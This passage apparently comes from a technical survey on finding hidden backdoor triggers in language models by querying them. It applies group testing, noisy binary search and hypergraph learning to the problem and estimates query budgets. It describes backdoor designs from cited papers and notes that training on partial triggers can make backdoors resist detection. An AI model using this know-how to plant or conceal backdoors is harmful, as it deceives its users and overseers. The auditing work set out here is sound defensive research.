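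When a trigger's tokens must be adjacent, doubling the prompt length halves the number of prompts needed, whatever the trigger's length. The tester therefore submits the same total amount of text, and long prompts lose their advantage. If the tokens could instead be anywhere in the prompt, doubling its length would still halve the number of prompts for a one-token trigger, but would cut it by a factor of 32 for a five-token trigger.

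How close together a trigger's words must be depends on how the model was trained. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained a model to misclassify text that contained "James Bond". The activation rate was 87% for the exact phrase, 74% with one word inserted between the names, 50% with two and 44% with twenty. Either name alone gave 41–43%, so the names separated by twenty words worked about as well as one name alone. The background rate was about 20%. Reversing the names also reduced the activation rate significantly. But when the team trained a model on several similar phrases, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land" alongside "James Bond", inserting twenty words made almost no difference (86%).

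A model can also require the trigger's tokens to be in order without requiring all of them. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model with a special memory component. The full trigger worked on 96.6% of inputs and the same tokens in reverse on 0.12%, yet the first five tokens alone worked on about 80%. The tester does not know how the attacker trained the model, so finding a two-token trigger could take 100 prompts or 500,000.

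### Filling the context with the whole vocabulary

Many current models accept prompts of more than 50,000 tokens, so a tester could put the entire vocabulary into one prompt, which would contain every possible trigger set. If that prompt activated the behaviour, the first search would end after one query, and prefix search would find a three-token trigger in at most 51 more. With half the vocabulary in each prompt, the average for the first search falls to about 2ᵏ prompts for a k-token trigger, or 32 for five tokens.

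Listing the whole vocabulary still works if the trigger tokens must appear in a fixed order but can have other tokens between them. One list and its reverse contain every pair of tokens in both orders. For longer triggers, the tester can shuffle the list until the tokens fall in the right order, which takes *k*! attempts on average, or 120 for five tokens. The method is impractical if the tokens must be adjacent, because a list of 50,000 tokens contains only 49,999 adjacent pairs. Even a two-token phrase would take about 50,000 such prompts.

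The other risk is dilution. A trigger that works in a short prompt may fail among tens of thousands of unrelated tokens, just as a test can miss one infected blood sample in a pool that is too large. Evidence is mixed on the related question of whether the trigger's position matters. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that position in the prompt had minimal effect. In *BadTemplate* (2026), which hides the backdoor instruction in the template that formats a conversation, the trigger worked best at the end of the input and worst in the middle.

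*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) gives a more discouraging example. Its backdoor restores knowledge that a model was trained to forget, but depends on the trigger being near the start of the prompt. The backdoor's success score was 42 with three irrelevant tokens before the trigger and 28 with seven. Such a trigger would probably do nothing in the middle of a 50,000-token list.

Nobody appears to have tested triggers in prompts that contain a whole vocabulary. Such a prompt may also disrupt the model so much that it cannot perform the task in which the behaviour would appear. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the model has no trigger. The tester could calibrate the method by planting a known trigger in a copy of the model and checking whether the long prompt produces the behaviour.

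### What a failed query can reveal

The tester learns very little from a failed query when answers are only yes or no. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) ask how much more the tester could learn from seeing the model's actual output. They study image classifiers, which output a class label, with a backdoor that makes the classifier return a target label.

The task is to find a functional trigger, which is any candidate whose activation rate reaches a chosen threshold. The tester faces one of *H* possible classifiers and knows how each would respond to every query, but not which one is present. Each classifier has exactly one functional trigger, and no two classifiers share one, so finding the trigger is equivalent to identifying the classifier. Each query tests one candidate and returns either the target label or one of four other labels.

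Hwang and Seok construct two families of classifiers, FAST and SLOW. A given candidate has the same activation rate on corresponding classifiers in both families. For each query, the number of classifiers that return each label is also the same. The families differ only in which classifiers return which label when a candidate fails. In FAST, the labels from successive failed queries are the binary digits of the classifier's number, so each query can halve the number of remaining classifiers. In SLOW, a failed query may eliminate only one classifier.

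The minimum number of queries that guarantees success is log₂(2*H*/3) for FAST and *H*/3 − 1 for SLOW when *H* is at least 12. If the tester learns only whether the target label appeared, both families need *H* − 1 queries.

| Possible classifiers (*H*) | FAST, labels returned | SLOW, labels returned | Either family, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

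Tolerating failures does not change the pattern. A tester who accepts a 50% chance of failure with 48 classifiers still needs 23 yes-or-no queries.

To check that real networks can behave this way, Hwang and Seok trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The candidate triggers were 4×4 pixel patterns in a corner of the image. They trained a separate network for every classifier in both families at all three sizes. All 6,048 responses matched the design. Every intended trigger worked on at least 99.9% of the test images, and no other candidate reached the 90% threshold. The query counts in the table therefore apply exactly to these networks.

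The yes-or-no result carries over to language models because its proof does not depend on images. A failed query rules out only the candidates it tested. One prompt tests many token sets at once, so the search takes about (*V*/*m*)ᵏ prompts instead of one query per set. Extra working triggers reduce the number of queries needed. In a variant where every classifier has two working triggers, the number of yes-or-no queries falls from *H* − 1 to *H*/2 − 1.

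The logarithmic count for FAST does not apply to a model backdoored by an attacker. It requires a tester who knows every possible model's responses in advance, and a model trained so that its responses to failed prompts identify which model it is. An attacker has no reason to train a model this way. Still, a language model's response to a prompt containing only part of the trigger may reveal something about the trigger, as happened with the model trained on "James Bond".

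Another experiment by Hwang and Seok suggests that attackers can suppress such clues. They first tested ordinary backdoored classifiers, using a search that improves a pixel pattern step by step. After 32,768 queries, the search had found a working trigger in 87% of trials with yes-or-no answers and 89% with labels. They then tested classifiers that had also been trained on 3,000 correctly labelled images, each with one trigger pixel missing. The search never found a working trigger for these classifiers, with either kind of answer. Hwang and Seok developed the search on the same classifiers they tested, so the exact rates may not generalise. But the added training resembles the method that Huang and colleagues used to stop language models from reacting to one key of a two-key trigger, so their method may also make those backdoors harder to find.

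### Triggers that work only sometimes

An unreliable trigger makes the first search longer. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove a lower bound on the number of queries needed to test programs trained by trial and error to choose actions. The tester has *M* candidate triggers and tries one per query. In a clean program, every candidate produces the behaviour at the same background rate. In a backdoored one, one unknown candidate produces it at a different rate. Let β be the information per query on that candidate, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how easily two distributions can be told apart from samples. Any test whose false alarm and miss rates add up to at most 1/3 needs at least a constant times *M*/β queries.

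The proof is short. If the tester makes *q* queries, the average candidate receives *q*/*M* of them, which supply *q*β/*M* units of information about it. By a standard inequality, the two error rates then add up to at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{q\beta}{2M}} .$$

For this to be at most 1/3, *q* must be at least 8*M*/(9β). Choosing queries adaptively does not help, because the tester doesn't know which candidate needs the extra queries.

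Weak signals take more queries to detect because β shrinks with the square of the difference between the rates. Shihab and colleagues consider 1,024 candidates and a background rate of 50%. The search takes on the order of 160,000 queries if the trigger raises the rate to 58%, and about 640,000 if it raises the rate to only 54%.

The bound also applies to detecting part of a trigger. In the model trained on "James Bond", a single name raised the rate from about 20% to 43%, which gives a β of about 0.12. Detecting one such token among 50,000, with one candidate per query, would take at least 376,000 queries.

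The same proof works for long prompts, with 10ᵏ in place of *M*, because each prompt in the running example tests one in 10ᵏ of the possible trigger sets. When a trigger works every time and never fires by accident, β is infinite and the bound gives no useful limit. For exact answers, Shihab and colleagues have a separate theorem, which implies that a tester with 1,024 candidates needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of identifying the right one.

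A search can be easy even when there are many possibilities. Shihab and colleagues give the example of a program that follows one of the 3,432 shortest paths across an 8×8 grid. A tester can identify the path in 14 queries by asking for each move in turn, because each answer rules out many paths. Deletion takes few queries for the same reason.

### What one known token is worth

If the tester already knows one trigger token and puts it in every prompt, only *k* − 1 tokens must be included by chance. The average number of prompts needed falls from (*V*/*m*)ᵏ to about (*V*/*m*)ᵏ⁻¹, so in the running example each known token makes the search ten times shorter. A five-token trigger takes 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000, or 1,000 if two tokens are known.

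Knowing one token helps far more when the tokens must be adjacent. Suppose the tester knows one token of a two-token phrase. A prompt can alternate that token with 2,500 candidates, so that each candidate appears both before and after it. About 20 prompts cover the whole vocabulary, compared with an average of 500,000 without knowing that token. For a three-token phrase, knowing one token and its position cuts the search from 25 billion prompts to about 1.5 million.

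*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a search around this idea. A vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences, too many to try. The method scores each token on its own by its effect on the model's confidence and internal activity, keeps the best 20, and extends those one token at a time in every order. That leaves roughly five million sequences to score. Each trigger token must have some measurable effect before the phrase is complete, so the method may fail on a model trained to ignore incomplete triggers. Instead of guessing, testers can also read trigger tokens from the model's weights, as Khilar does, or prompt the model to reproduce its training data.

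## Unreliable answers: theory and query budgets

Prefix search finds four trigger tokens among 1,024 candidates in at most 44 queries if every answer is right. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all 44 are right only about 1% of the time. Extra queries can make the search reliable. The number needed depends on how often each kind of error occurs and whether repeating a prompt produces the same error.

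### Sources of error

Answers can be wrong in two ways. In a missed activation, the behaviour does not appear even though the whole trigger is in the prompt. The tester attributes this to the tokens just removed, so tokens outside the trigger look required. In a false activation, the behaviour appears even though part of the trigger is missing, so required tokens look unnecessary.

| Source of error | Missed activations | False activations |
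|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of outputs | yes | yes |
| Activation rate below one | yes | no |
| Background rate above zero | no | yes |
| Judge overlooks the behaviour | yes | no |
| Judge sees behaviour that is not there | no | yes |
| Long prompt dilutes the trigger | yes | no |

Chatbots usually pick each output token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same prompt can produce the behaviour on one run and not on the next. A tester can make the model always pick the most probable token, which removes most of this variation, but the answers can still be wrong.

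The judge's errors add to the model's. Suppose the behaviour occurs on 90% of runs with the whole trigger and 2% without it, and the judge catches 95% of real cases but wrongly flags 3% of other outputs. The judge then reports the behaviour on 86% of runs with the trigger and 5% without it, and about 60% of the false activations come from the judge's false alarms. It therefore makes sense to measure both rates using the judge's verdicts. A hundred runs of the activating prompt, and a hundred with every candidate replaced by filler, give each rate to within about ten percentage points.

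Some queries give no usable answer, for example because the model refuses to respond. Aldridge and colleagues call such results erasures. They require far fewer extra queries than wrong answers do, because the tester knows which queries to repeat. If 10% of queries are inconclusive, getting 44 usable answers takes about 49 queries on average. It is therefore more useful for a judge to mark unclear responses as inconclusive than to guess.

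### How one wrong answer misleads a bisection

In the earlier example, there are 16 candidates and the trigger is tokens 3, 6 and 13. The first query keeps tokens 1 to 8, and the correct answer is no. If the answer is wrongly yes, the tester discards tokens 9 to 16, including token 13, and looks for the last trigger token among 1 to 8. The trigger is never complete after that, so every correct answer is no. The bisection moves right each time and wrongly identifies token 8 as part of the trigger. If the tester continues the search, it only adds tokens 7, 6, 5 and so on, until all of tokens 1 to 8 have been kept.

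A missed activation does less damage. Suppose the tester has narrowed the range to tokens 13 to 16, tests the prompt with only tokens 1 to 14, and misses the activation. The search moves to tokens 15 and 16 and wrongly identifies 15 as part of the trigger. But tokens 1 to 14 are still candidates, so later bisections find 13, 6 and 3. The tester ends up with the whole trigger plus one extra token, which can be found by removing each recovered token in turn and retesting.

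False activations are thus the more dangerous error in prefix search. Testing the recovered set several times at the end is a safeguard that takes few queries. If the set does not activate the behaviour, the search has probably lost a required token.

### Repeating each query

The simplest remedy is to ask each question an odd number of times and take the majority answer. With a 10% error rate and nine repeats, the majority is wrong only if at least five of the nine answers are wrong, which has a probability of

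$$\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{9-j}\approx 0.00089 .$$

Asking each of the 44 questions nine times takes 396 queries, and the chance of at least one wrong majority is about 3.9%. With fewer repeats, the search fails more often, in about 11% of runs with seven repeats, 31% with five and 71% with three.

*Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) gives a general formula for how many repeats are enough. The formula is more cautious than the exact calculation and requires 14 repeats here. Under it, the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of the reliability required, so a search with ten times as many questions needs just a few more repeats of each.

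### Sequential tests

Repeating every query a fixed number of times wastes queries on easy cases. With nine repeats, for example, if the first five answers agree, the last four cannot change the majority. A sequential test instead stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, for quality control in manufacturing.

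With a 10% error rate in both directions, each yes multiplies the odds that the behaviour is really activated by nine, and each no divides them by nine. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the difference between their counts matters. If the tester stops when one answer leads by four, the odds in its favour are 9⁴ to 1, so the chance of error is 1 in 6,562. About two-thirds of questions end after four queries, and the average is five.

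This reduces the budget for 44 questions from 396 queries to an average of about 220, and the failure rate from 3.9% to 0.7%. Gu and Xu (2023) prove a bound on the average length of this test in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, and it also comes to five queries per question here. The number of queries now varies from run to run, so a tester with a strict limit should leave some margin.

### Channel capacity and the minimum budget

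Sequential tests still treat each question separately. Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of queries any method needs by treating each query as a noisy channel. The input is the right answer, and the output is the answer the tester sees, which may be wrong. The *capacity* of the channel is the most information, in bits, that one use can convey on average.

For answers that are wrong with probability *p* in either direction, the capacity is

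$$C = 1-h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Here *h*(*p*) measures how much uncertainty the errors add. It rises from zero, when answers are always right and each can supply a full bit, to one, when answers are wrong half the time and supply no information. At *p* = 0.1 the capacity is 0.531 bits per answer.

Identifying four trigger tokens among 1,024 takes 35.4 bits, by the counting bound. At 0.531 bits per query, the tester needs at least

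$$\frac{35.4}{0.531} \approx 67$$

queries on average for near-certain success. Accepting a 4% risk of failure lowers this only to about 64. The sequential test uses more than three times the minimum, and fixed repetition six times.

### Noisy binary search

Part of that gap comes from settling every question before asking the next. Noisy binary search instead keeps a probability for each possible position of the last trigger token. Because any answer may be wrong, each one updates all the probabilities without ruling out any position. The search then tests the prefix that splits the total probability most evenly.

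The table shows how this repairs the mistake in the 16-token example. Each position starts with a probability of 1/16. After a yes, the tester multiplies the probabilities of positions inside the prefix by 0.9 and the rest by 0.1. After a no, it does the reverse. In both cases, it then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

| Candidates kept | Answer | Range left in ordinary bisection | Probability that the last trigger token is in 9–16 |
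|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | yes (wrong) | 1–8 | 10% |
| 1–4 | no | 5–8 | 17% |
| 1–6 | no | 7–8 | 28% |
| 1–7 | no | 8 | 44% |
| 1–8 | no | finished | 87.5% |

The first four queries happen to be the same in both methods. Ordinary bisection then returns token 8, while the probabilistic search tests tokens 1 to 8 again because the evidence for that prefix has weakened.

Gu and Xu quote a bound for an older algorithm of this kind, by Burnashev and Zigangirov. If every position is equally likely at the start, finding one position among *n* with error probability δ takes at most

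$$\frac{\log_2 n+\log_2(1/\delta)+\log_2((1-p)/p)}{C}$$

queries on average. With 1,024 positions and a 1% risk of error, this is about 37. Four searches, plus sequential tests to check whether each set is complete, take at most about 170 queries, with a total failure rate of around 4%. Gu and Xu also prove a sharper formula for very long lists. It would give about 115 queries in all, but it omits terms that may matter with only 1,024 candidates.

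*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) lets the chance of a yes vary with position, provided it never falls as the position increases. This suits a backdoor whose activation rate rises gradually as a prompt gains more of the trigger. The tester chooses a target rate and looks for the position where the activation rate crosses it. In the paper's experiments, with rates 0.1 above and below the target, the method beat simple repetition once there were at least 1,000 positions, and used 2.3 times fewer samples with a billion positions. So for a prompt of ordinary length, noisy binary search improves on fixed repetition, but its advantage over a sequential test may be modest.

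### Unequal error rates

*Noisy group testing via spatial coupling* (2024) calls equal error rates unrealistic for applications, and backdoors are no exception. Let *a* be the rate at which the tester sees the behaviour with the whole trigger present, and *b* the rate with part of it missing. The capacity becomes

$$C=\max_q\left[h(qa+(1-q)b)-q\,h(a)-(1-q)\,h(b)\right],$$

where *q* is the share of queries that keep the whole trigger. The tester influences *q* by choosing how much to remove.

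With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2, the errors are still symmetric, the capacity is 0.278 bits, and the minimum is about 127 queries. If *b* rises to 0.5, the capacity falls to 0.073 bits and the minimum rises to about 484 queries. *b* can be this high when part of a trigger often produces the behavior. In the model trained on "James Bond", either name alone roughly doubled the background rate, so the higher rate applies to a deletion test that removes only one name.

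The practical methods become more expensive too. All the noisy cases below have a failure rate of about 4% or less.

| Rate with whole trigger | Rate with part missing | Capacity (bits) | Minimum queries | Sequential tests, average | Fixed repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 36 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 67 | 220 | 396 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.278 | 127 | 440 | 1,012 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.073 | 484 | about 1,600 | about 4,300 |

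A simple majority no longer works in the last row, because a prompt with an incomplete trigger produces a majority of yes answers about half the time. The tester should require about two-thirds of the answers to be yes. The sequential test also has to give a no more weight than a yes, because a no is 2.5 times as likely without the whole trigger as with it (0.5 against 0.2), while a yes is only 1.6 times as likely with the whole trigger as without it (0.8 against 0.5).

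Gretta and Price note that as the two rates approach each other, the capacity shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between them. Halving the gap by raising *b* from 0.5 to 0.65 increases the minimum from 484 queries to about 1,720. Shihab and colleagues found the same inverse-square growth in the number of queries needed to find a first activating prompt.

A low background rate greatly reduces the number of queries needed. If *a* is 0.8 but the behaviour never appears without the whole trigger, the minimum is 57 queries. One activation then shows that the prompt contains the whole trigger, and five failures in a row leave a 0.03% chance that the trigger was complete. Errors can't make the search lose a required token, but in under 2% of runs they add a token that isn't part of the trigger. In all other runs, the search takes at most 220 queries. A tester choosing between two prompts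 or two judges may therefore do better with the one that produces fewer false activations, even if it misses more real ones.

### Dilution

Extra text can weaken a trigger, as in the backdoor whose score fell when a few irrelevant tokens came first. Deleting tokens during the search shortens the prompt, which may change the activation rate. Replacing them with the same amount of filler keeps the length constant, which should make the rate steadier. *Efficient Decoding Schemes for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) models tests in which both error rates depend on the number of items in the pool. Its method repeats each test and takes the majority result, which requires every error rate to stay below one half.

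In blood testing, healthy samples can dilute an infected one enough that the test misses it. Aldridge and colleagues describe a standard model in which each infected sample independently goes unnoticed with probability ϑ, so a pool with ℓ infected samples tests positive with probability 1 − ϑ^ℓ. In a deletion test, a positive result means that the behaviour disappears, so the model describes a backdoor that sometimes fires on an incomplete trigger. If ϑ is 0.5, removing one trigger token stops the behaviour 50% of the time, and removing two stops it 75% of the time. A long prompt that weakens a complete trigger causes the opposite error, because the behaviour can disappear even when no trigger token has been removed.

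This kind of dilution favours removing larger groups. *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime* (2021) finds that in random designs, the best probability of including an item in a pool rises with the level of dilution. *Boolean Compressed Sensing and Noisy Group Testing* (2009) proves that a number of tests proportional to *k* log *n*/(1 − ϑ)² is enough. At ϑ = 0.5, this bound is four times what it is without dilution, although the minimum number of tests needed may grow more slowly.

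### Theorems on noisy adaptive group testing

Teo and Scarlett carry noisy binary search over to group testing. They divide the items into groups, check which groups contain an infected person, and search each of those for the first one by testing longer and shorter prefixes. Their best method needs, on average, about

$$\frac{k\log_2(n/k)}{C}+\frac{k\log_2 k}{(1-2p)\log_2((1-p)/p)}$$

tests. The first term is the cost of locating the infected people, and the second is the cost of confirming each one. The method does not need to know *k*.

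The theorem assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. It also applies in the limit where *n* grows without bound, *k* grows faster than log *n* but more slowly than *n*, and the failure rate falls slowly towards zero. A four-token trigger is far from that limit. The formula gives about 63 queries for the running example, which is below the minimum of 67 for near-certain success, so it cannot serve as a budget. A simpler theorem by Teo and Scarlett covers small *k*, but it does not specify how many queries confirmation takes.

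*Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (Scarlett, 2018) proves that some confirmation tests are unavoidable when *k* is large. To distinguish a set of *k* infected people from the same set with one person missing, the tester needs tests in which that person is the only infected one. If there are too few of these tests for each person, errors will probably make somebody's status ambiguous. The resulting lower bound on the number of tests is *k* log *k* divided by log((1 − *p*)/*p*).

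Scarlett also finds that a similar lower bound applies when healthy pools sometimes test positive but infected pools never test negative. When the errors go only the other way, the capacity bound is achievable. In deletion tests, the first and harder case corresponds to a backdoor that sometimes fails to fire but never fires by accident. A low background rate is still an advantage in the running example, because the extra bound matters only for long triggers. With four tokens and an activation rate of 0.8, it would be between three and four queries, far below the capacity bound.

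In the 2026 edition of their survey, Aldridge and colleagues say that a gap remains between the best methods and the lower bounds when infected people are a shrinking share of the population. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (2024) closes the gap when that share is constant. A short prompt made up largely of trigger tokens is closer to this second case.

Simulations give some support at realistic sizes. Teo and Scarlett tested the simplest version of their method on 500 items, ten of them infected, with a 5% error rate. It used significantly fewer tests on average than two of the best non-adaptive methods. For its binary search, the method used an algorithm by Karp and Kleinberg. That algorithm did worse than simple repetition in Gretta and Price's experiments, so a better search might save more tests.

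Another approach tracks the probabilities of whole sets of infected people. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing using Bayesian Sequential Experimental Design* (2020) represents these probabilities with a sample of plausible sets and chooses each round of groups to be as informative as possible. This method substantially outperformed several alternatives in simulations. A tester searching for a trigger could use it to incorporate a prior belief that the trigger's tokens are probably adjacent. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups chosen per round, which matters less if the tester sends one query at a time.

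### Errors that recur

All these budgets assume that errors are independent. An activation rate of 0.9 could mean that every prompt with the trigger works on 90% of runs, in which case a majority vote over nine repeats is almost always right. It could also mean that 90% of prompts always work and 10% never do, and repeating a prompt that never works gives the same wrong answer all nine times. Published activation rates are usually averages over prompts, so a tester cannot tell from them which case applies.

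Intermediate cases are also possible. If the results of repeated runs have a correlation of *c*, then *r* repeats carry about as much information as

$$\frac{r}{1+(r-1)c}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine repeats are worth 1.8 independent queries, and no number of repeats is worth more than two.

Sorting theory has a similar problem. Gu and Xu note that no method can reliably sort a whole list if it may compare each pair of items only once and some comparisons are wrong. Noisy binary search is also vulnerable when a prompt always gives the wrong answer. For example, only the prefix ending at token 13 can show whether the last trigger token is token 13 or token 14, so repeating that prompt does not help if its answer is always wrong.

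The remedy is to change the text around the candidates while keeping the same candidates in the same order. The tester can ask a different question after the trigger, use different filler or move the candidate block elsewhere in the prompt. If the old surroundings caused the error, it may then disappear. Removing random groups has a similar benefit, because each token's status then depends on many different prompts.

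New surroundings can introduce their own errors, so each needs two controls. The behaviour should appear when all the candidates are present, but not when filler replaces them all. A tester could find nine surroundings that pass both controls and ask all 44 questions once in each. This takes the same 396 queries as plain repetition, plus at least 18 for the controls. It should be more reliable than plain repetition if the errors depend on the surroundings.

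Some errors persist however the surrounding text changes. A judge that mistakes a harmless phrase for the hidden behaviour will do so wherever the phrase appears, and filler that contains a trigger token will hide that token's importance every time. The tester can check for these errors by reading a sample of outputs, using a second judge, and repeating the final deletion tests with unrelated filler.

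## Interacting tokens under yes-or-no answers

The proofs for deletion assumed that the prompt contains one trigger set and that the behaviour requires every token in it. But in real triggers, one word may stand in for another, or any few words from a list may be enough. Some deletion methods then miss trigger tokens even when every answer is right. Prefix search still returns a working trigger, though perhaps not the only one.

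### Substitute tokens

Suppose the behaviour appears when a prompt contains token A and either B or C, and the tester has an activating prompt with all three. Removing A stops the behaviour, but removing only B or only C does not, because the other is still present. A tester who removes one token at a time from the full prompt therefore reports only A, which does not trigger the behaviour by itself.

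Prefix search does better. If the tokens come in the order A, B, C, the shortest activating prefix ends at B. With B held in place, the next search finds A, and the result is {A, B}. If C comes before B, the result is {A, C}. Both are *minimal activating sets*, meaning that each activates the behaviour but stops doing so if any one token is removed.

If any two of A, B and C are enough to trigger the behavior, removing one token at a time identifies none of them, because two always remain. Prefix search returns whichever two come first.

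In general, single removal finds only the tokens that belong to every minimal activating set. It finds only A when those sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, and it finds nothing when they are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, because no token is in all three. The one-round design with random groups has the same limit, because it rules out B if A and C cause activation in any prompt without B.

The tester can fix single removal by permanently leaving out any token whose removal doesn't stop the behaviour. If any two of A, B and C are enough to trigger the behaviour, the tester removes A, the behaviour continues, and A stays out. Removing B or C now stops the behaviour, so the result is {B, C}. This still takes one query per candidate. Hwang's generalized binary splitting needs the same change, because otherwise it may rule out B in one group and C in another.

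Substitutes can also arise by accident. If a trigger token occurs twice in the prompt, either copy can replace the other, so removing one token at a time misses both. When position does not matter, the tester can avoid this by treating all copies of a token as one candidate.

### Why prefix search returns a minimal set

The proof needs only monotonicity, meaning that adding tokens never switches the behaviour off. Number the candidates from 1 to *n*, and let *t*₁, …, *t*ₛ be the positions of the tokens in the order the search finds them. Each new token comes before the previous one in the list, so *t*₁ is the largest position.

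The returned set activates the behaviour, because the search stops only when that happens. Now take away any one token *t*ᵢ. The tokens found earlier remain, and so do the tokens found later, which all have numbers below *t*ᵢ. Therefore

$$\{t_1,\dots,t_s\}\setminus\{t_i\}\;\subseteq\;\{t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\}\cup\{1,\dots,t_i-1\}.$$

The set on the right does not activate the behaviour, because the shortest activating prefix at that stage ended at *t*ᵢ. By monotonicity, none of its subsets does either. Every token in the returned set is therefore necessary.

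The earlier limit on the number of queries still holds, except that *k* is now the size of the set the search finds. *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) gives a very similar procedure for chemicals that react only in certain combinations. The procedure finds one reacting combination of up to *r* chemicals with about *r* log₂ *n* queries.

There can be more than one minimal set. Rodler gives an example with five logical statements: "not C", "if B then A", "if B then C", "not A" and "B". They contain two minimal contradictions. One is "B", "if B then A" and "not A", and the other is "B", "if B then C" and "not C". A search for one minimal set returns only one of these.

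Prefix search finds the minimal set whose last token comes earliest in the list, breaking ties by the second-to-last token, and so on. The tester can therefore look for other sets by searching in a different order. This doesn't require rearranging the prompt, because the tester can blank out any candidates and leave the rest in place.

Someone filtering triggers out of users' prompts may need every minimal set, because a filter that blocks only A with B still lets A with C through.

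### Finding every minimal set

Finding all the minimal sets means learning a hidden hypergraph again, now with one hyperedge for each minimal set. Computer scientists also call this learning a *monotone DNF*. A DNF (disjunctive normal form) is a formula such as "(A and B) or (A and C)", which joins tokens with "and" into terms and joins the terms with "or". It is monotone if it contains no "not". Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014) note in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* that every monotone function has exactly one such formula without redundant terms, so the list of minimal sets describes a monotone behaviour completely.

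Abasi and colleagues describe a simple way to extend a partial list of minimal sets. The tester removes one token from each known set and tests the remaining tokens. An undiscovered minimal set cannot contain all of a known one, so it lacks at least one token from each, and some choice of removals leaves it intact. If the behaviour still occurs after a removal, prefix search on the remaining tokens finds a new set. If every choice of removals stops the behaviour, the list is complete.

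Suppose the trigger is A together with either B or C, and the tester has found the set {A, B}. Removing A stops the behaviour but removing B does not, so the tester searches the remaining tokens and finds {A, C}. The tester then checks that the behaviour stops when A is removed, and also when B and C are removed together. Any other way of removing a token from each set removes A and another token, so there is no third set.

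Abasi and colleagues show that this takes on the order of *r*ᵐ⁻¹ + *rm* log *n* queries for *m* sets of up to *r* tokens. Ruling out a fourth set when three four-token sets are known takes at most 64 prompts, but ruling out an eleventh when ten are known can take about a million. By contrast, the counting bound for ten four-token sets among 1,024 candidates is 333 queries.

### How small sets can hide a large one

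No method can avoid this growth in every case. Angluin and Chen (2004), in *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge*, prove that learning *m* sets of up to *r* tokens can require on the order of

$$\left(\frac{2m}{r}\right)^{r/2}$$

queries. The bound applies when *m* is large compared with *r*, and it comes from an arrangement in which many two-token sets hide one larger set.

For example, take 40 tokens in four groups of ten. Any two tokens from the same group activate the behaviour, which gives 4 × 45 = 180 pairs. One hidden set of four tokens, one from each group, also activates it. A prompt with two tokens from the same group always activates the behaviour, so the tester learns nothing about the hidden set from it. Any other prompt has at most one token from each group, so it can test at most one of the 10,000 possible hidden sets. Even after learning all 180 pairs, the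 tester needs 9,999 queries in the worst case to find the hidden set, while the counting bound for this step is 14.

The same arrangement gives the general formula. With *r* groups of *g* tokens, there are about *rg*²/2 pairs within the groups. A total of *m* sets therefore allows groups of about $\sqrt{2m/r}$ tokens, and the number of possible hidden sets is the group size raised to the power *r*.

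A few long sets can also make another set hard to find. In a construction by Abasi and colleagues, the tokens are divided into blocks. Each complete block activates the behaviour, and so does a hidden set containing all but one token of every block. With three blocks of five tokens, the hidden set has 12 tokens and could be any of 125 sets. A prompt containing a complete block activates the behaviour whether or not it contains the hidden set. A prompt that tests for the hidden set must therefore omit a token from every block, so it can again test only one possibility.

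These results matter little to someone who needs only one working trigger, because the token sets that hide other triggers are easy to find. But they rule out any efficient method that guarantees a complete list of triggers for every monotone backdoor.

### Cases that escape the bound

The hard arrangement with 180 pairs depends on sets of different sizes. If every set has exactly *r* tokens, Angluin and Chen's method uses a number of queries proportional to *m*, but the multiplier includes 2⁴ʳ, which is 65,536 for four-token sets. If the largest and smallest sets differ by Δ tokens, the number of queries grows as *m* to the power 1 + Δ/2, and no method can achieve a lower exponent.

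In *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016) keep the number and size of the sets fixed while the candidate pool grows. Their method matches the counting bound, using about *mr* log₂ *n* queries. It finds relevant tokens by bisection, then exhaustively tests combinations of them. The formula omits these tests because their number does not depend on *n*, but they could account for most of the queries for a prompt of ordinary length.

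Sets that share no tokens are easier too. Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang (2022), in *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs*, test random subsets of the candidates until each minimal set has appeared in a prompt without any other. Within such a prompt, the tester has only one required set to find, as in the simple case. The method takes on the order of *n* log⁵ *n* queries for *n* candidates. If all sets are the same size and a token may belong to two of them, their one-round method needs on the order of (2*n*)³ log² *n* queries. For 1,024 candidates, (2*n*)³ alone is more than eight billion.

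Two recent results assume that the sets are random. Austhof and colleagues give every possible set of *k* tokens the same small chance of being a hyperedge. If the expected number of hyperedges is *m*, on the order of *m* log *n* queries in a single round can recover them all. For three-token sets, though, the program checks every possible triple, so working out the hyperedges from the answers takes at least on the order of *n*³ steps.

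*A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) reduces this computation while keeping the number of queries the same up to a constant factor. The program starts with large blocks of tokens and discards any combination of three blocks that appeared together in a prompt without activating the trigger. It then splits the blocks in the remaining combinations into thirds and repeats. The method covers only three-token sets, because the number of combinations to track grows exponentially with set size.

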